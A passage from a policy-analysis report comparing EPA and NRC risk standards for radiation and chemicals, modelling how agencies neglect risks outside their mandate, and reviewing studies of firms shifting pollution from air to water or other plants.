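Those doses are close to the level that EPA accepts. Since 2014, EPA's Superfund guidance has treated a dose standard from another law as protective only if it is 12 millirem a year or less, down from 15. By the 2002 committee's factor, 30 years of exposure at 12 millirem a year carries a risk of about 3 in 10,000, so EPA also accepts somewhat more than 1 in 10,000. The difference between the agencies at a site like Sequoyah Fuels may therefore be quite small if the NRC insists on ALARA and the owner carries out the plan. But one plan's goals don't show what ALARA usually achieves, and nobody had yet measured the doses after the clean-up.

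The gap between the two systems is wider, however, than the official risk figures suggest. Scientists know the risks of radiation from large studies of people, including survivors of the atomic bombs, miners and medical patients, so EPA can publish a best estimate. For most chemicals they have only experiments on animals given large doses, so EPA publishes a plausible upper bound, and the true risk is probably lower. If a chemical and a radioactive contaminant both have an official risk of 1 in 10,000, the chemical is therefore likely to be the more tightly controlled.

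Some of that extra protection disappears when a person is exposed to many chemicals at once. Radiation regulators usually add up the doses from every radioactive material at a site, but EPA mostly sets air and drinking-water standards for one chemical at a time. Ten chemicals that each pose a risk of 1 in 10,000 would together pose a risk of about 1 in 1,000, more than the scaled risk from 25 millirem. Under Superfund, however, EPA considers the combined risk from a site.

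Natural background radiation is another source of disagreement. Excluding indoor radon, it gives people about as much radiation as the ICRP's whole limit, and many radiation specialists see little point in reducing much smaller doses. Neither the ICRP nor EPA accepts that argument, because regulators can control a factory, whereas people cannot avoid the background. Chemicals may also have a comparable background. NRC (1996), a staff paper, records that the commissioners told their staff to explore this question with EPA. Overy and Richardson cite research suggesting that arsenic, benzene and other chemicals can carry background risks of around 1 in 1,000.

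### Attempts to agree on one standard

In 1992 EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, published a commentary on bringing the two systems together. EPA now presents it as support for treating radiation like a chemical, but the passages EPA quotes are more neutral. In them, the board listed regulating radiation "exactly as chemical risks are now regulated" as one of several options, said the choice was a matter of policy, and urged EPA's leaders to explain whichever option they chose. Overy and Richardson name the board as the most prominent source of the worry that EPA's radiation standards had departed from the traditional approach.

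The National Academy of Sciences reached a similar view in 1999, when it compared EPA's guidelines for naturally radioactive materials that industry has concentrated with those of other bodies. It preferred EPA's way of estimating risk to the NRC's, because EPA took more account of age and of how different organs respond. But it found that the differences between the guidelines came from policy and had no scientific or technical basis, so more research would not settle how much risk to accept.

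EPA and the NRC tried to negotiate, and in 1992 they signed an agreement on resolving their differences. The NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, later said at a commission briefing that conflicting requirements served nobody, least of all the public. Progress was slow, and the General Accounting Office's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1994) blamed disagreements between agencies, whose mandates overlapped, for leaving major sources of radiation without standards for years.

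EPA acted on its own within Superfund in 1997, when it told staff to apply its usual cancer risk range to radioactive materials. Walker (2024), in *U.S. EPA Superfund Remedial Program's Approach for Risk Harmonization*, describes the current approach. This staff presentation has a disclaimer that it does not represent agency policy, but it summarises guidance that does, mainly from 1997 and 2014. Under that guidance, staff should use consistent models and the same land-use assumptions for radiation and chemicals, and should not base a clean-up on the NRC's dose limits.

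Radiation and chemical regulators should also check results in the same way, because two agencies could agree on a single risk figure and still protect residents quite differently. On residential land, a chemical limit may apply to every sample, whereas radiation surveys often average over an area. If nine plots contain no contamination and a tenth has five times the limit, the average is half the limit, so the land would pass under averaging but fail if the limit applied to every sample.

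According to Walker, about 66 of the 1,797 sites on Superfund's priorities list have radioactive contamination. All of these sites also have chemical contamination (EPA, 2024), so EPA staff on the programme can hardly avoid dealing with both.

### Whether effort followed the mandate

If agencies concentrate on the risks assigned to them, cleanup plans at NRC sites should address radiation more carefully than chemicals. Sequoyah Fuels fits that pattern. Tran and colleagues found that its planners calculated no target cancer risk for chemicals in the soil. But the planners set a radium goal of 1 picocurie per gram, stricter than the 3 picocuries per gram at Teledyne Wah Chang, a metals plant in Oregon that EPA regulated under Superfund. They did screen for arsenic and other toxic substances, and they planned to remove soil contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic industrial oils.

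The time horizons differed as well. Planners looked 1,000 years ahead at three of the study's six sites, all three of which had radioactive waste. At the one site with only chemical waste, a landfill in New York State, the remedies covered 30 years. A long horizon makes sense for radioactive waste because some radioactive materials last for millennia, and the same reasoning should apply to arsenic and lead, which never decay.

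Planners at Fernald, a former uranium plant in Ohio, went furthest in treating radioactive and chemical hazards together. DOE owned the site and cleaned it up under an agreement with EPA. The planners estimated the combined cancer risk from both kinds of contaminant, for people on the site and for farmers nearby, and also used ALARA to set goals for uranium. One would expect planners to treat the hazards together when a single legal process covers both.

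Teledyne Wah Chang is harder to explain that way, because it was also a Superfund site and one agency had authority over both hazards under one statute. Its planners still followed the separate habits of the radiation and chemical professions, screening chemicals against a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 and radium in soil against a standard written for uranium mill waste. Their goal for gamma radiation could have meant a lifetime risk of up to 1 in 100 for somebody who never left the site. That assumption is unrealistic, but it is similar to those EPA uses for chemicals.

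The case studies are limited evidence. The researchers chose the six sites partly because information was easy to get, EPA helped pay for the work, and the sites' methods differed so much that the researchers thought the remaining risks could not be compared. The studies did help to weaken one rival explanation, that the public forces agencies to be stricter about radiation, because residents reacted to chemical and radioactive waste in much the same way. They worried most about particular rivers and aquifers.

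Hanford, the former plutonium works in Washington State, is a better test of effort because it concerns the daily protection of workers. Its underground tanks hold waste that is both radioactive and chemically toxic, and they vent vapours that workers have blamed for breathing problems and other illnesses. After a series of reports in 2014, the company running the tanks asked the Savannah River National Laboratory to assemble a panel of outside experts. The panel concluded that the evidence strongly suggested a link between the vapours and the symptoms. The company had relied on measurements of average exposure over a shift, which could miss a short, intense burst. The panel's recommendations included bringing the chemical vapour programme to parity with the programmes for radiation and flammable gas.

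That recommendation implies that the chemical programme had fallen behind. DOE was responsible for protecting the tank workers from both hazards, so a boundary between agencies cannot be the whole reason. One likely cause is the site's history as a nuclear works, since its managers and specialists had built their careers around radiation. Another is that chemicals are harder to measure. A handheld instrument can detect many kinds of radiation at once, but no single instrument identifies all the chemicals that may come out of a tank.

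### The ADVANCE Act and the 2025 executive order

Since 2024, Congress and the president have pressed the NRC to give more weight to the benefits of nuclear power. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include a commitment to regulate efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The statement the NRC adopted in January 2025 refers to "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act still requires the agency to protect public health and safety.

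President Trump's executive order of 23 May 2025 went further, directing the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, health and the environment. It also directed the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the assumption that every dose carries some risk in proportion to its size, which the order described as the basis for ALARA. The NRC was to consider replacing them with fixed dose limits, after consulting EPA and other departments. The order required final rules within 18 months, by November 2026.

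Replacing ALARA with fixed limits would matter most where ALARA has kept doses below the existing limit. At Sequoyah Fuels, a plan that stopped at 25 millirem would have allowed about three times as much uranium in the soil. Without ALARA, the gap between the NRC's standard and EPA's would be close to the sixfold or greater difference implied by the numbers alone. If the NRC instead adopted a fixed limit of 12 millirem, it could drop ALARA and still satisfy EPA's test for a dose standard.

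If the NRC also weighed the benefits of nuclear power against radiation risk, it would come closer to applying the ICRP's first test, justification, which American radiation agencies have generally left to others. But this would not make the agency responsible for any more of the chemical hazards at the sites it licenses.

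## Why an agency concentrates on the risks it is assigned

Legal boundaries are only one possible reason why an agency concentrates on some risks and neglects others, as the handling of chemical vapours at Hanford suggests. A small model can show how much harm the neglect might do, and makes the possible causes easier to compare.

### One rule and two risks

In this model, which uses invented numbers, a regulator chooses how strict to make a rule, from *x* = 0 (no rule) to *x* = 1 (the strictest rule). The target risk kills 100(1 − *x*)² people a year, and the rule creates a countervailing risk that kills 60*x*². Because of the squares, early increases in strictness prevent many deaths and cause few, but later ones prevent fewer and cause more. Tightening the rule from 0.9 to 1 prevents one death a year and causes about 11.

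Suppose the countervailing risk belongs to another agency, and the regulator counts only the target risk. It will set *x* = 1, and 60 people will die. A regulator that counted every death would instead minimise

100(1 − *x*)² + 60*x*²

Total deaths are lowest when 200(1 − *x*) = 120*x*, which gives *x* = 0.625. About 14 people then die from the target risk and 23 from the side effect, or 37.5 in total. Counting only the target risk therefore results in 22.5 more deaths a year.

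Officials may also count outside deaths at a discount. If they give each one the weight *w* from the airbag example, they choose

*x* = 100 / (100 + 60*w*)

| Weight *w* | Strictness *x* | Deaths from target risk | Deaths from side effect | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.3 | 53.4 | 53.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 1.7 | 45.4 | 47.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 5.3 | 35.5 | 40.8 |
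| 1 | 0.625 | 14.1 | 23.4 | 37.5 |

An agency that gives outside deaths half weight avoids about 85% of the unnecessary deaths, because total deaths change slowly near their lowest point. Most of the gain therefore comes from getting officials to take the outside risk moderately seriously. A later section covers the evidence on what weights real agencies use.

The result also depends on the risks following curves rather than straight lines. If the target risk killed 100(1 − *x*) people and the side effect killed 60*x*, each step towards strictness would prevent more deaths than it caused. Every regulator would then choose *x* = 1, whatever its weight, and the narrow mandate would do no harm.

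Wiener compares several rules of thumb for handling side effects. The medical maxim "do no harm" would forbid the rule altogether, and 100 people would die. A requirement that rules do more good than harm would allow every version, because even the strictest (*x* = 1) prevents 100 deaths and causes 60. Wiener prefers to maximise the difference between the harm a rule prevents and the harm it causes, which is 40 deaths at *x* = 1 but 62.5 at *x* = 0.625.

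### When the side effect is a benefit

An agency that ignores an ancillary benefit makes the opposite mistake and regulates too little. Suppose a different rule has no harmful side effects but has a financial cost that society considers as bad as 100*x*² deaths. The target risk again kills 100(1 − *x*)² people, and the rule also reduces an outside risk of the same size.

A regulator that weighs only the target risk against the cost will choose *x* = 0.5, and 25 people will die from each risk. If it counted both risks, it would choose *x* = 0.67, and total deaths would fall from 50 to about 22. The cost would rise, but the sum of deaths and costs would fall from 75 to 67. The error arises only because the rule has a cost, since a regulator that counted only the target risk would still make a free rule as strict as possible.

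In *The Unintended Consequences of Safety Regulation*, Abdukadirov (2013) argues that agencies already count a rule's good side effects (ancillary benefits), which strengthen the case for it, but have strong incentives to overlook the bad ones (countervailing risks). The Mercatus Center, which published the paper, promotes market-oriented policy. If Abdukadirov is right, the limits of the mandate can't fully explain why agencies overlook these risks, since both kinds of side effect may lie outside it. Officials would be choosing what to count according to whether it helped them justify the rule.

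### The risk protection frontier

The choices open to the regulator form what Wiener and John Graham called a *risk protection frontier*, adapted from the curve economists use to show how much of two goods a country can produce with limited resources. One axis measures protection against the target risk and the other measures protection against the countervailing risk. Along the frontier, a regulator can increase one only by reducing the other. In the model, *x* = 1 is at one end and *x* = 0 is at the other, and the weight *w* determines which point the agency chooses.

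A new technology can move the whole frontier outwards, so that both risks fall. Wiener calls this a "risk-superior" move and gives the "smart" airbag as an example. Suppose an invention cuts the side effect in the model from 60*x*² deaths to 20*x*². Under a regulator that counts everything, total deaths fall from 37.5 to 16.7, saving about 21 lives. Under the narrow regulator they fall from 60 to 20, saving 40, but that regulator has less reason to ask for the invention because it does not count deaths from the side effect.

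People responsible for both risks may still neglect one of them. In the 1860s the surgeon Joseph Lister developed antiseptics against the infections that often killed patients after an operation. Wiener reports that deaths from infection after amputations at one hospital fell from 45% to 15%. Many London surgeons still resisted the method for about two decades, even though the patients at risk were their own, partly because they resented the suggestion that their incisions did harm.

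### What pushes the weight towards zero

Wiener gives four causes of neglected side effects: divided jurisdiction, selective attention to certain hazards, pressure from vocal groups, and the cost of analysis. Only divided jurisdiction depends directly on how the law assigns risks.

When jurisdiction is divided, an agency gains little by monitoring how its rules affect another agency's field, and it may never receive the information. Wiener supports this with evidence from hospitals, where one specialist may unknowingly prescribe a drug that another specialist knows the patient is allergic to. In the New York study he relies on, 72% of injuries from treatment did not come from a doctor's error, and he concludes that fragmentation was probably the main source. The figure doesn't establish this, because most of the injuries followed treatment that met the normal standard of care, and a correctly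 chosen drug can have side effects even in a perfectly coordinated hospital. A hospital is also a single organisation, so its departments can fail to communicate without any legal boundary between them.

Wiener's comparison with doctors is more useful for explaining financial incentives. An average adverse drug reaction added about $2,000 to a patient's bill. A doctor who charges for each treatment may earn more when this happens, whereas one who receives a fixed monthly sum may lose money and so has a reason to prevent it. Wiener wanted someone to compare injury rates under the two payment systems, but no one seemed to have done so. A regulator usually pays nothing when its rule injures people outside its mandate, so it lacks the financial reason to prevent harm that a doctor on a fixed payment has.

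An agency can give some risks more attention than others even within its mandate. When NHTSA issued its 1984 rule on airbags and automatic seat belts, it had no reliable data from real crashes, and its estimates relied on tests with a dummy the size of an adult man. Abdukadirov cites later research which found that airbags reduced deaths by 24% among adults but increased them by 34% among children under 10, whose safety was also NHTSA's responsibility. He also cites a study which found that EPA set stricter Superfund clean-up targets for well-publicised chemicals than for equally risky ones that got less publicity.

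Breyer called one form of the problem "tunnel vision", in which an agency pursues a single goal too far. He also criticised agencies for trying to remove "the last 10 percent" of a risk, when most of it can be removed at reasonable cost. In the model, this is the step from 0.9 to 1. Abdukadirov applies tunnel vision to the Transportation Security Administration, which took over airport screening after the attacks of September 2001. He cites estimates that the extra inconvenience led 6% of passengers to drive instead of fly, and that it caused more than 100 road deaths in the last quarter of 2002. Road deaths were not the agency's responsibility, so this is an outside risk. But the estimates don't show whether the agency's officials failed to foresee the deaths or foresaw them and accepted them.

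Pressure from vocal groups can lead an agency to neglect risks even when no boundary in its mandate excludes them. In *Reforming Risk Regulation*, Noll (1996) notes that neither voters nor politicians can easily judge technical risks. Politicians can limit the opposition they face by creating agencies that respond mainly when a group cares enough to organise. They do this by setting rules on who must prove that a regulation is needed, who may challenge it in court, and whether outsiders can force the agency to take up a case. An agency with such rules will respond to public alarm, which Noll thinks is only weakly linked to the size of a risk.

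People harmed by a policy's side effects often have little power to object. Children killed by airbags had no political voice. When Congress required fuel companies to use more ethanol in 2005, American farmers and environmentalists supported the policy, while poor people abroad had almost no way to object to higher food prices. Abdukadirov uses the case to criticise EPA, which carried out the policy, but Congress created the requirement, and no agency's mandate prevented Congress from considering food prices.

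The cost of analysis can make some neglect sensible. Let the side effect kill *cx*² people, where *c* was 60 before. An agency that ignores it loses

*c*² / (100 + *c*)

lives compared with the best choice. That is 22.5 lives when *c* is 60 but only 0.9 when *c* is 10. Ignoring a small side effect therefore does very little damage, but an agency may not know whether a side effect is small until it has studied it. Deciding how much to spend on finding out raises the same difficulty again, without end. Wiener thought institutions could handle this better than mathematics could, for example by doing the analysis in stages and checking whether the first rough guesses had been any good.

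Blame and limited budgets probably strengthen all these causes. Legislators are likely to question an agency's leaders about deaths from its assigned risk, but they may never learn that one of the agency's rules led to a death in another field. Abdukadirov adds that agencies hesitate to spend limited money studying trade-offs, particularly when they might then have to choose publicly between two groups of victims.

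### Why effort goes to the visible task

How much weight an agency gives a risk also depends on what its staff gain by working on it. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) draws on a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which a worker divides effort between tasks. If the employer can measure only one task and rewards it strongly, the worker neglects the others. For example, a post office that cuts its costs while keeping delivery times constant may misdeliver more letters. An employer who cares about every task may therefore do better to pay a flat salary, as governments mostly do.

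Officials on flat salaries still want promotion, re-election or a good job elsewhere, and for these they need a reputation for talent. In Tirole's model, an official's performance equals talent multiplied by effort, and nobody yet knows how talented the official is. If observers expect no effort on a task, they learn nothing about talent from the result and do not reward it, so the official has no reason to try. If they expect effort, they take a good result as a sign of talent, which makes trying worthwhile. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, even when the task is equally useful to society in both cases.

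A nuclear inspector might be promoted for finding radiation hazards but not for writing a careful report on an unguarded walkway. The inspector could therefore give the walkway little time, even if willing to protect workers from falls.

Officials may still concentrate on one task when their agency is formally assigned a second. If an untalented official would fail at both tasks, success at one is enough to prove talent, so it makes sense to concentrate on that one. Officials have a career reason to divide their effort only if they must succeed at both tasks to prove themselves.

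Because more than one pattern can sustain itself, something has to determine which task counts. Tirole suggests that a clear statute, a forceful leader or the norms of a profession can do this. A mandate can therefore concentrate effort on one risk without forbidding officials to consider others. At the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, lawyers emphasise the legal side of a case and economists the economic side, perhaps because each group wants to impress future employers in its own profession. Career concerns may have had a similar effect on radiation specialists at Hanford.

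This also explains why an agency's *mission*, the work its staff treat as central, can be narrower than its mandate. Tirole quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who observed that diplomats took little interest in embassy security and that engineers at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, cared more about efficient generation than about the environment. Lee (2016) finds in *Beyond Agency Core Mission* that an agency's core mission usually covers only some of its statutory duties, typically those that fit together well. Lee cites critics who objected when the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, vigorously enforced a law against bribing foreign officials. Congress had assigned it that job, but the critics thought it should concentrate on protecting investors.

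### The case for a narrow mission

An agency with a narrow mission does a lot of harm in the model, but giving every risk to the same agency could backfire. In the model from *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999), officials have weaker incentives when their agency pursues several missions than when it specialises. The problem is worse when outsiders cannot tell which mission the officials are pursuing. Observers then give less credit for a success and less blame for a failure, so officials have less reason to work hard at any of the missions.

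In the earlier example, a merged agency that counts all deaths equally brings total deaths to 37.5, compared with 60 under a narrow agency that ignores the side effect. The merger is therefore worthwhile unless the loss of focus raises deaths by more than 60%. But if the separate agency already gives deaths outside its mandate half weight, the total is 40.8, and a loss of focus that raises deaths by only 9% would cancel the gain. The case for merging agencies therefore depends heavily on how much they neglect outside risks while they are separate.

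Tirole also explains why a government might deliberately give a ministry a narrow mandate. Suppose a state-owned electricity company starts to build a nuclear plant and runs far over budget. A government that weighs all the costs and benefits may still finish the plant, because the money already spent is gone and the benefits may exceed the remaining cost. The company can foresee this, so it has little reason to control its costs. If a finance ministry that cares only about the budget takes control, the threat to cancel becomes believable. However, the ministry may sometimes cancel a plant worth finishing, and the threat works only if the prime minister does not routinely overrule the ministry.

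Narrow missions may also produce better information. Tirole compares specialised ministries to advocates, who each look for evidence for their own side and so reveal more about the options than a neutral official would. A chemical safety agency, for instance, has a reason to find hazards that a nuclear agency missed. The arrangement works only if each important interest has an advocate and someone weighs the arguments. Lee accepts that a narrow mission helps an agency motivate its staff, develop expertise and balance its objectives. But he argues that Congress must also consider the risks left uncovered, duplicated work and the cost of coordinating agencies.

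Whether to divide two tasks between agencies depends on how the tasks interact. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (2000), in *Multitask agency problems*, discuss how to group tasks, along with competition for effort, conflicts between tasks and the missions that officials adopt. The reasoning above favours separate agencies when both tasks need the same staff time and one is much easier to measure. It favours a single agency when one decision determines both risks, as the choice of *x* does, because two specialist agencies would have to agree on every rule.

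### Agencies that settle for an acceptable result

The economist Herbert Simon argued that organisations usually *satisfice*, meaning they look for a result that is good enough and then stop. Suppose a regulator still ignores the side effect but stops tightening the rule once the target risk kills no more than 4 people a year. It stops at *x* = 0.8, where the side effect kills 38.4 people and the total is 42.4. This agency gives outside deaths no weight, yet it does nearly as well as one that optimises and gives them half weight, because stopping early limits the side effect. The prediction that narrow agencies will make their rules as strict as possible therefore fails if agencies satisfice.

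A more important prediction, that an agency will not respond to harm it does not count, holds whether the agency optimises or satisfices. If the side effect becomes twice as deadly, the regulator in this example keeps *x* at 0.8, and the total rises to 80.8 deaths. A regulator that counted every death would relax the rule to 0.45 and hold the total to 54.5. An agency will also have no interest in an invention that reduces only the harm it does not count.

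Satisficing makes neglect harder to detect. Officials may act on an outside harm only when it passes some limit, so a researcher who saw only small changes in the harm would wrongly conclude that they ignored it. If the limit is 50 deaths, they do nothing about the original 38.4 but have to act when doubling the side effect raises it to 76.8. At that point, no version of the rule keeps the target risk at 4 deaths or fewer and the side effect at 50 or fewer. The agency must relax one of its standards or look for a better technology, so the clash could prompt a risk-superior move. NHTSA allowed less forceful airbags only in 1997, after the children's deaths. This is consistent with a limit of this kind on tolerated harm, but equally consistent with an agency that was slow to learn.

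The political scientist Charles Lindblom made a more radical objection in 1959. He thought officials could not analyse every consequence and should make small changes while openly neglecting some important effects. Even with small steps, an agency in the model that tightened its rule a little each year until the target risk stopped falling would end up at *x* = 1. Lindblom relied on other agencies to act as watchdogs for the interests it neglected. If one of them objected and could bargain, the two might settle near *x* = 0.77, the choice of an agency with *w* = 0.5, even if the first agency's officials cared nothing for outside deaths. The weight *w* can thus come from bargaining between agencies as well as from officials' beliefs. Wiener doubted that every interest would have a watchdog, because information moves slowly between agencies and large, scattered groups find it hard to organise.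 This doubt is strongest for a risk that falls into a gap, where no agency has a duty to object.

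## How regulated firms shift harm to where the rule does not apply

A rule's side effects also depend on how firms respond to it. Gibson (2016), in *Regulation-induced pollution substitution*, retells a case that the journalist Charles Duhigg reported in 2009. A power plant facing lawsuits over air quality installed scrubbers, which spray water and chemicals into the exhaust to trap pollutants. The plant then dumped the liquid waste into a nearby river.

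This is an example of *risk displacement*, the movement of harm from a regulated place, medium or substance to a less regulated one. Here the harm moved from air to water. A company can also move production to another county, or replace a banned pesticide with a legal one that is also hazardous, which Wiener lists among the possible side effects of regulation.

A firm can shift harm without trying to evade a rule. Limits on air pollution make each pound released to the air more expensive, because filters and scrubbers use electricity, chemicals and spare parts. Gibson estimates that, for most technologies, these running costs range from a third of the equipment's capital cost to the full amount. Releasing waste to water or land then becomes cheaper by comparison, especially where the rules are looser. The Clean Water Act's priority list, for example, contains 126 chemicals, compared with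 the 689 toxic chemicals in Gibson's data.

### Why other releases may rise or fall

Economists often treat pollution as an input that a plant uses, like fuel. Let *A* be the plant's releases to air and *W* its releases to water, and let *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>W</sub> be what each pound costs the plant, including any trouble with regulators. In a simple version of Gibson's model,

ln(*W*/*A*) = constant + *σ* ln(*p*<sub>A</sub>/*p*<sub>W</sub>)

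The number *σ* measures how easily the plant can switch between air and water releases. If *σ* is 0.5, a 10% rise in the relative price of air releases increases the ratio of water to air releases by about 5%.

The plant may also produce less, which tends to reduce every kind of release. Suppose it releases 600 pounds of a chemical to air and 100 to water. Cutting output by a quarter lowers these to 450 and 75. The plant then fits a scrubber that moves some of the remaining chemical from air to water, so air releases fall to 350 pounds and water releases rise to 90. The ratio of water to air releases has risen from 0.17 to 0.26 because the plant has shifted pollution from air to water, but the river still receives less than before. Assessing the effect on the river therefore requires the amount released to water as well as the ratio.

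### Studies that found little shifting to water or land

Under the Clean Air Act, EPA sets air quality standards for six common pollutants. If any monitor in a county records pollution above a standard, EPA usually designates the whole county as "nonattainment", and the state must then tighten its limits on industrial plants there. Researchers can compare these plants with similar ones in other counties, which don't face the extra limits. Most of the evidence on displacement comes from combining these designations with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public EPA database in which large plants report the chemicals they release each year.

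Sigman (1996), in *Cross-Media Pollution*, used the inventory's reports for 1987 to 1990 to study chlorinated solvents, which factories use to clean metal, among other things. Limits on air emissions did not push solvents into other waste, and plants generated less waste as well, perhaps because they used less solvent. But when hazardous waste became more expensive to manage, air emissions rose as firms shifted pollution from waste to air. Sigman (1992), in *The Effects of Hazardous Waste Taxes on Generation and Disposal*, had found that state taxes on hazardous waste reduced total solvent waste only slightly.

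Greenstone's 2003 study, *Estimating Regulation-Induced Substitution*, compared iron and steel plants in nonattainment counties with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1997. Nonattainment was associated with lower releases of lead, particulates (fine solid or liquid particles) and the pollutants that form ozone. Releases to all other media fell about as much as releases to air, so he found little evidence that plants had shifted pollution from air to other media. He had no data on output, so he could not tell how much of the fall came from making less steel, although he saw some signs that releases per unit of output had also declined.

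Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2009) examined chemical manufacturers' releases of volatile organic compounds, which evaporate easily and can help form ozone. She used changes in employment as a stand-in for changes in output. According to Gibson's summary of her results, air regulation did not increase releases to other media.

### A doubling of releases to water

Gibson (2019), in *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, found that plants regulated for particulates increased their releases to water by 105% and their ratio of water to air releases by 177%.

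In the 2016 working paper, Gibson used reports from 1992 to 2014 and found that plants in nonattainment counties reduced their air releases only if they were within about a kilometre of a monitor whose readings had exceeded the standard. State regulators seemed to concentrate on the plants most likely to affect those readings. He therefore counted a plant as regulated only if it was within 1.07 kilometres of such a monitor, and compared the change in each regulated plant's releases with the change at other plants over the same years.

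Gibson estimated that regulated plants cut their air releases by 38% but increased their water releases by 105%. For a plant that had started with 600 pounds to air and 100 to water, that would mean 228 fewer pounds to air and 105 more to water. Gibson found no clear change in releases to land, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one.

The estimate for water is also uncertain. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from an increase of 6% to an increase of nearly 300%. It also changes with the distance used to decide which plants count as regulated:

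| Maximum distance from a failing monitor | Estimated change in water releases | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 km | +65% | −20% to +237% |
| 1.02 km | +90% | −3% to +272% |
| 1.07 km | +105% | +6% to +297% |
| 1.12 km | +72% | −12% to +237% |
| 1.17 km | +46% | −21% to +172% |

All five estimates are positive, but only the one at 1.07 kilometres has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Gibson chose that distance using the data on air releases, which makes it less likely that he picked it to produce a striking result for water. But the doubling is the largest of the five estimates, and a smaller increase would also fit the data well.

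The results for individual industries raise another doubt. Among producers of primary metals, releases to water more than tripled, while releases to air fell by only 4%, which is too small a change to distinguish from zero. If air regulation had pushed pollution into the water, one would expect a larger fall in air releases. Wood products fit the theory better. Their air releases fell by 65% and their on-site releases to land roughly tripled, though that increase was less certain.

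### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from deciding which plants the rule affected. Greenstone and Gamper-Rabindran compared whole counties. In Gibson's data, only about 5% of the yearly plant records from nonattainment counties came from plants he counted as regulated. If those plants double their releases to water and the rest don't change theirs, the average increase across the county is only about 4%. Gibson's county-wide estimate showed no significant change, but its standard error was about 8%, so it could easily miss an effect of that size.

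The earlier studies also looked at yearly changes in releases instead of their level. Plants usually make most of their reductions in the first few years and then stop. A plant that cuts its air releases by 38% and then holds them steady averages a decline of only about 5% a year over a decade. When Gibson analysed yearly changes, he too found a reduction of about 5%.

The effect of an air limit also depends on the pollutant. A factory can stop using a solvent, which reduces releases to every medium, but particulates trapped by a filter or scrubber still have to be disposed of. So Sigman's finding that air limits reduced solvent waste is compatible with Gibson's finding that particulate limits increased releases to water.

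All these studies share the weaknesses of the Toxics Release Inventory. Small plants do not have to report, and large ones usually submit estimates from engineering models instead of measurements. The inventory has no direct measure of output, and some plant locations are wrong. Reported pollution rose sixfold between 1990 and 1991 because the reporting requirements changed, so Gibson dropped the years before 1992, but Greenstone's period includes the jump. Plants can face penalties for false reports but not for high releases, so they have less reason to understate their releases.

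Even accurate reports of pounds released would be a poor measure of harm, because a pound of one chemical can be far more toxic than a pound of another. When Gibson weighted the releases by toxicity, the estimated increase in releases to water was larger but even less certain. Toxicity weights for the same chemical can differ a thousandfold, depending on the method.

EPA long tolerated some displacement of this kind. Gibson quotes the agency calling the well-known side effects of air pollution controls "normal" and assuming that their costs were reasonable. But in 1998 it issued air and water rules for pulp and paper mills together, partly to reduce the burden on the mills (Gray and Shadbegian 2015, *Multimedia Pollution Regulation and Environmental Performance*). In 2015 it also restricted wastewater from air pollution controls at power plants and set standards for storing coal ash. Gibson's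 data end before the 2015 rules, so power plants may have had less opportunity to shift pollution since then.

### Moving pollution to another plant

A company with several plants can meet a local limit by moving production from one to another. Gibson found that regulating a plant increased air releases by 11% (13% in the paper's 2016 version) at each of the company's plants in attainment counties. The increase per plant is small, but the average affected company had 21 such plants in the same broad industry and only 1.4 regulated ones.

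For the average company, the 2016 figures imply a reduction of 4,772 pounds a year at regulated plants and an increase of 2,740 pounds elsewhere, which offset 57% of the reduction. With the published figure of 11% and everything else unchanged, the increase would have offset about 49%. The uncertainty is much larger than the difference between these two estimates. If the reduction at regulated plants is held fixed, the confidence interval for the increase elsewhere runs from about 13% to more than 100% of the reduction.

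A pound of pollution may do less harm when it moves to an attainment county, because these counties have cleaner air and, on average, about a third as many people as nonattainment counties. If the harm from each pound were proportional to a county's population, the displaced pollution would cancel about 19% of the health benefit instead of 57%.

In *Intrafirm Leakage*, Soliman (2020) found more displacement under a different standard, the ozone limits that EPA extended to about 200 more counties in 2004. Because the inventory often listed subsidiaries as separate firms, he linked its plants to their publicly traded parent companies. Regulated plants in heavily polluting industries cut their releases of volatile organic compounds by 19% to 24%, while unregulated plants owned by the same companies in the same narrow industries increased theirs by 28% to 30%. After accounting for plant openings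 and closings, Soliman found no overall reduction in releases from companies subject to the rule.

He compared plants whose owners had a regulated plant elsewhere with plants whose owners had none. The increase was large and statistically significant only when he compared plants within the same county and year. There is a good reason for that adjustment, since it removes the effects of local booms, slumps and other environmental rules, but the result depends heavily on it.

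Soliman's other results support his explanation that companies were serving the same customers from different plants. He found displacement in industries whose products are easy to transport, such as pharmaceuticals, but none in industries such as concrete, which is expensive to transport. He also found no displacement between plants in different industries. Companies with more than one regulated plant were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to open a plant in an unregulated area or keep one running there.

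Researchers often estimate the Clean Air Act's benefits by comparing regulated counties with unregulated ones. If the rule makes the unregulated counties dirtier, as Gibson and Soliman argue, then part of the difference is displaced pollution rather than a real improvement, and many of these estimates are too high.

Companies can also take advantage of a boundary when they choose where to build. *Downwind and out* (2021) found that coal-fired power plants tended to be in places where less of their own county or state lay downwind. Coal plants need water and rivers often form borders, which could explain why plants are near borders, but would not alone explain why they favour the downwind side. Natural gas plants, which face much less pressure over their emissions, showed no such tendency. The pattern among coal plants persisted after Congress passed the Clean Air Act, even though the act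 was partly meant to control cross-border pollution.

### Benzene at the Yorktown refinery

A narrow rule can waste money even if it doesn't shift pollution elsewhere. In 1989 the oil company Amoco and EPA began a joint study of everything Amoco's refinery at Yorktown, Virginia, released into the air, water and ground. A year later EPA issued a rule on wastewater containing benzene, which causes leukaemia. Complying would cost the refinery about $31 million.

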